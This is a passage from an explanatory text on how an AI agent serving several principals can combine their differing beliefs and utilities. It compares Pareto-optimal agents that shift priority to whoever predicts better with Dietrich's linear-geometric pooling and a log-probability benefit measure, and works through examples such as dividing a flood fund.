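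Kurata and Nakamura point out that reluctance can be spurious too, even among people with the same beliefs. Suppose Jasper and Kamal both say only that the probability of a documentary is between 0.25 and 0.75. Each gets 5 from the film they like and −3 from the other. The expected utility of going could be as low as −1 for either of them, so neither is confident that going is at least as good as staying. But their average utility is 1 whichever film it is. If the agent had to stay at home whenever neither of them was confident about going, it would give up a guaranteed gain in average utility because each fears the film the other likes.

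An agent that infers people's wishes from their choices can't reliably tell which agreements are spurious. Jasper would make the same choices if he gave each kind of film a probability of 0.50 and had utilities of 4.5 and −2.5. Kamal's choices could be explained the same way, with the two utilities swapped. They would then have the same beliefs, and a group using their average utility would go to the cinema. Dietrich notes that choices alone can't separate beliefs from values if how much someone cares about a result may depend on the circumstances. The agent therefore has to ask Jasper and Kamal what they believe.

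### Giving priority to whoever predicts better

Some researchers keep the full Pareto condition and change how the agent uses it. A policy is a plan for what to do after every possible observation. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by their own beliefs and utilities.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each owner 20. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.90 × 30 = 27.

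A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities couldn't do this. It would give Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight was below 1/3, split the cake if her weight was between 1/3 and 2/3, and give Alice the whole cake if her weight was above 2/3. The colour could affect its choice only when options tied.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the general rule. After each observation, a Pareto-optimal agent chooses the action that maximises

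w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(U₂).

Here w₁ is the first principal's starting weight, and P₁(observations) is the probability, under that principal's beliefs, of everything the agent has seen, given the agent's actions. E₁(U₁) is the utility the first principal now expects from the action and the rest of the plan. The agent uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal, and it shifts priority towards whoever predicted its observations better.

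The proof has two steps. First, if the agent can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex set, and every point on the efficient edge of that set maximises some weighted sum of the two. Second, each principal's expected utility at the start is a sum over possible observations, with each term multiplied by the probability that principal gives the observation. The agent can choose a different action for each observation, so it maximises the weighted sum by maximising the term for each observation separately, and each of these terms has the form shown above. If the principals share the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change. The rule then reduces to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, under which the agent maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities.

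The weights shift by the same arithmetic that lets a linear pool commute with updating, but here they determine how much each member's wishes count as well as their forecasts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, compares the agent to someone unsure which of two worlds they live in, each with its own facts and its own correct goal, so that learning about the facts also changes the goal. The comparison explains the algebra, but it gives no reason to think Ben deserves more money for being right about the river.

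### Dividing a fund of 100

Suppose the agent will divide a fund of 100 between Ana and Ben at the end of the season, and each cares only about their own share. Ana puts the probability of a flood of any size at 0.10, and Ben puts it at 0.50. The agent could divide the money evenly whatever happens. Or it could give Ana 90 and Ben 10 if there is no flood, and give Ben all 100 if there is one.

| Policy | No flood (Ana/Ben) | Flood (Ana/Ben) | Ana expects | Ben expects |
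|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50 | 50 |
| Bet | 90/10 | 0/100 | 81 | 55 |
| Smaller bet | 64/36 | 17/83 | 59.5 | 59.5 |

Ana and Ben each expect to do better with the bet than with the even split. The bet is Pareto-optimal with starting weights of 0.357 for Ana and 0.643 for Ben. If there is no flood, the agent multiplies these weights by 0.90 and 0.50, which makes them equal, so any division of the money is optimal, including 90/10. If there is a flood, the agent multiplies them by 0.10 and 0.50, which makes Ben's weight nine times Ana's, so he gets all the money.

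With equal starting weights, Ana would get the whole 100 if there was no flood, and Ben would get it if there was. Ben would then expect 50, the same as from the even split, so he would have no reason to sign. Critch stresses that Pareto optimality alone doesn't settle a negotiation. Always giving everything to Ana is Pareto-optimal too. Ana and Ben still have to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies, and each will compare them with what they could get without a deal.

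The smaller bet suits people for whom doubling their money is worth the same however much they have. With equal starting weights, the agent then divides the fund in proportion to the probabilities Ana and Ben gave to what happened. The ratio of Ana's share to Ben's is 0.90 to 0.50 if there is no flood and 0.10 to 0.50 if there is one. Ana values this policy as much as getting 56.2 for sure, and Ben as much as getting 54.5 for sure, so both still prefer it to the even split.

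An outsider with a single set of probabilities sees no gain. The payments always total 100, so Ana and Ben together expect 136 from the larger bet only because they use different probabilities. At the linear pool's 0.30 chance of a flood, Ana should expect 63 and Ben 37. The cake bet lowers total utility, producing 30 units whatever the colour, compared with 40 from an even split. Both bets fail the no-betting condition. Ana should prefer the larger bet to an even split only if the chance of a flood is below 4/9, and Ben only if it is above 4/9.

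Whether an agent should arrange such bets depends on what its principals have asked it to do. If Ana and Ben are adults dividing their own money and want to bet on their forecasts, the agent has little reason to refuse. It is harder to defend a public agency that lets a town's share of emergency funds depend on how well its council forecast last year's rain.

### When one principal has lost the bet

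After a flood, the agent pays Ben 100 and Ana nothing. Ana may well complain that one flood is weak evidence that she forecasts badly, since she gave it a probability of 0.10, and she may also have a damaged house to repair. But the agent is carrying out an exchange, not judging her skill, and the exchange would have given her 40 more than an even split if the season had stayed dry. The repairs are a better objection, but she should raise it before she agrees to the exchange. If money would be worth more to her after a flood, her utility function should include that, and the agent would then arrange a smaller bet or one that protects her.

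Desai and colleagues studied how losing principals would see the agent's behaviour. They simulated an agent on a grid with two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believed that every move would succeed, and the second that each move would fail with a probability of 0.2. In a world without failures, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successful moves, which shifted the odds towards the first principal by a factor of about six, it turned round. The researchers then ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate the reward the second principal would expect. It stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. They acknowledge that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

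The first principal's position was more fragile, because they had given zero probability to the first move failing. When it did fail, in a world where moves could fail, their weight fell to zero and could never recover. Careless near-zero probabilities are dangerous here too, but they hurt the principal who reports them.

A losing principal will want to renegotiate, but the winner has no reason to agree. At every stage, the rest of the plan is still Pareto-optimal by the principals' updated beliefs, so any change that helps Ana makes Ben worse off. She needs leverage, such as a right to withdraw her half of the fund. If either of them can take out 50 after seeing whether the river floods, the agent can't enforce any bet. If leaving early costs 20, so that each can be sure of only 30, the agent can still offer a 65/35 split if there is no flood and 30/70 if there is. Ana would expect 61.5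 and Ben 52.5. Critch and Russell see a use for such policies in contracts between companies or states, provided the parties remain willing to honour the contract after its bets are settled.

Agreeing in advance on how to use evidence works better than renegotiating after each piece of news. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo study experts who hold different beliefs and bargain over a collective decision. When the experts bargain after the evidence arrives, their decision responds too little to it, compared with a plan agreed beforehand.

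The theorem also assumes that, when Ana and Ben make the plan, each knows the other's beliefs and has already had a chance to learn from them. If Ben has read an engineer's report that Ana hasn't seen, her side of the bet is a mistake. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for the report. An agent that has a duty to both should make sure they have shared their evidence before it offers the bet.

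Principals can also gain by misreporting their beliefs. In the smaller bet, if Ben is honest, Ana does best by reporting a probability of 0.82 for no flood instead of her true 0.90. The policy is then worth as much to her as a guaranteed 57.0, up from 56.2, while its value to Ben falls from 54.5 to 52.8. Ana earns a little less in dry seasons but loses less in a flood. This is a counterexample to the view of one reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper by Desai and colleagues, who thought that principals would have no reason to cheat because an accurate model earns more priority. Critch also warns that principals may overstate what they could get without a deal, or how much the agent's decisions affect them.

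Another reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair result to an efficient but lopsided one. Ana gains 31 from the larger bet and Ben gains only 5, so Ben could reasonably turn it down. The bet also pays Ben if there is a flood. If he controls a floodgate, or if the agent relies on him to fill sandbags, he now gains 90 from the fund by doing the job badly. Critch and Russell leave the case of principals who can still affect events to later work.

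### Averaging values and pooling beliefs geometrically

Dietrich starts from a different ideal, in which the group itself behaves like one rational person. Such a group has one utility function and one set of probabilities, prefers whatever has the higher expected utility, and updates by Bayes' rule when everyone learns something. Dietrich adds two mild conditions. The group must respect its members' agreements when they all hold the same probabilities, and small changes in the members' preferences must not make the group's preferences jump. With three or more possible states of the world, only linear-geometric rules meet all these requirements. They combine the members' probabilities in a logarithmic pool and their utilities in a weighted sum:

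group utility = v₁ × u₁ + v₂ × u₂ + …

The value weights v can differ from the weights in the logarithmic pool, so Ben could have more say than Ana about the river while both have an equal say about what the money is for. The conditions also allow Ana's value weight to be negative, in which case the group would count her wishes against her. This cannot happen if the group must respect shared weak preferences as well as shared indifference. With only two states, the same conditions also permit linear pooling of beliefs.

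To illustrate the theorem, Dietrich adapts a story from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler about two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Both get 1 from winning and 0 from not fighting, but the first gets −5 from losing and the second gets 0. The first gentleman would win only if he is stronger. The second would win if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon | Expected utility of a duel |
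|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Group, linear beliefs | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Group, geometric beliefs | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.74 |

Both gentlemen want to fight because each expects to win, but the group refuses whether it pools their beliefs linearly or geometrically. Then everyone learns that the second gentleman doesn't have a better weapon. With geometric beliefs, the duel is now worth 0.01 to the group, whether it updates its old probabilities or pools the gentlemen's new ones. With linear beliefs, it is worth 0.08 if the group updates its old probabilities but −0.19 if it pools the new ones. So a linear group that had planned to fight if there was no better weapon would refuse after learning there was none, if it pooled the new probabilities.

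### Where the two results part

Both approaches use Bayesian updating and weighted sums of utilities, but they divide the fund differently. Suppose again that doubling a share is worth the same to Ana and Ben however large it is. A linear-geometric agent with equal value weights divides the money evenly whether or not the river floods, because its pooled belief about floods doesn't affect how to divide 100 fairly. A Pareto-optimal agent shifts money towards whoever predicted better.

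The two approaches differ in their Pareto axiom. Desai and colleagues require the agent to respect every unanimous preference between policies, whatever beliefs lie behind it. Dietrich requires this only when members give the same probabilities to all events, and in that case both approaches give Harsanyi's fixed weights. When members' probabilities differ, Mongin's theorem implies that an agent with one utility function and one set of probabilities can't satisfy the stronger axiom without a dictator. Desai and colleagues' agent satisfies it by giving up the single utility function. It values money for Ana more in a dry season than in a flood because she thought a dry season more likely.

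| | Desai and colleagues | Dietrich |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements the agent must respect | All | Those of members with identical probabilities |
| Utility function | Mix of members' utilities varies with what happens | Same mix in every state |
| Effect of shared news on whose wishes count | Moves priority to the better predictor | None |
| Division of the fund (Ana/Ben) | 64/36 without a flood, 17/83 with one | 50/50 either way |

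Dietrich's proof also shows why a group of this kind can't settle bets. Bayesian updating changes probabilities but not utilities. In Dietrich's model, any two sets of member beliefs can be linked by a short chain of updates and reversed updates. The group's utility function stays the same at every step, so it can't depend on the members' beliefs.

A linear-geometric agent can discard its old forecasts and pool the members' current ones with the same weights as before. A Pareto-optimal agent must keep a record of the starting weights, the date they applied and how well each member has predicted since. If it reset the weights to equal every spring, it would cancel bets that were still running.

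Dietrich's weaker axiom also has a drawback. Rodrigo and Stefan agreed that the probability of "no rain" was 0.50, but the logarithmic pool raised it to 0.515. Both would be indifferent between a certain 0.50 and a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry, but the group would prefer the ticket. Their agreement is not obviously spurious, and the condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would protect it. Dietrich conjectures that no reasonable rule can satisfy that condition and also update by Bayes' rule, unless one member dictates the group's beliefs.

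### When pooling itself counts as a benefit

Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo remove the distinction between beliefs and wishes in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and read the distribution as a description of what the agent favours and tends to bring about. An outcome's value to an agent is the logarithm of the probability that agent gives it. A member benefits from joining a group if its average value is higher under the group's distribution P than under its own distribution pᵢ:

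benefit = (average of ln pᵢ under P) − (average of ln pᵢ under pᵢ).

With two outcomes, a logarithmic pool can't benefit one of two members who disagree without harming the other. For either outcome, the pooled probability lies between the two members' probabilities. The member with the lower probability gains from the increase only if they gave the outcome more than one half, and the member with the higher probability gains from the decrease only if they gave it less than one half. Both can't gain, because the lower probability can't be above one half while the higher is below it.

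With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every member. Suppose Ana gives no flood, a minor flood and a major flood probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and Ben gives them 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The pool is 0.918, 0.041 and 0.041, and each member's benefit is about 0.016. A linear pool can never benefit every member, because it is at least as spread out, measured by entropy, as the members' forecasts are on average, and it also differs from those forecasts. The weighted average of the benefits is therefore negative unless the forecasts are identical. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random, which can turn out badly for everyone who isn't chosen.

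The result doesn't guarantee a benefit for any particular group. With Ana's and Ben's actual forecasts and equal weights, the logarithmic pool leaves Ben 0.05 better off but Ana 0.35 worse off. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no choice of positive weights benefits every member.

Principals like Ana and Ben would have good reason to reject this measure. Ben gives a major flood a probability of 0.40 because he fears one. The measure values a major flood at −0.92 for him and a minor flood at −2.30, which would mean he prefers losing his house to getting his garden wet. And when the agent raises its probability of no flood from 0.90 to 0.918, the risk of a flood doesn't fall. Ana and Ben agreed on 0.90, so the agent has only become more willing to leave them without insurance. The "benefit" in the example comes from the same distortion that made Rodrigo and Stefan's group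 too confident of a dry day.

The measure makes more sense when the probabilities describe what an agent will do. A language model chooses its next word by drawing from a distribution, so a higher probability makes a word more likely to appear. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because developers train these models to give high log probability to text, and they present the theory as an idealised baseline for thinking about competing tendencies inside one model. Even there, an agent's own distribution is a strange standard, because an agent would usually score better by concentrating probability on its favourite outcome than by following its own distribution. A group can therefore appear to help its members merely by being more decisive.

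Their proof that a member can benefit from a pool while one of that member's parts loses does carry over to principals. If Ana speaks for a family, or Ben for a company, the agent can't assume that a deal good for the representative is good for the people represented. To find out, it has to ask those people separately what they want and what they expect to happen.
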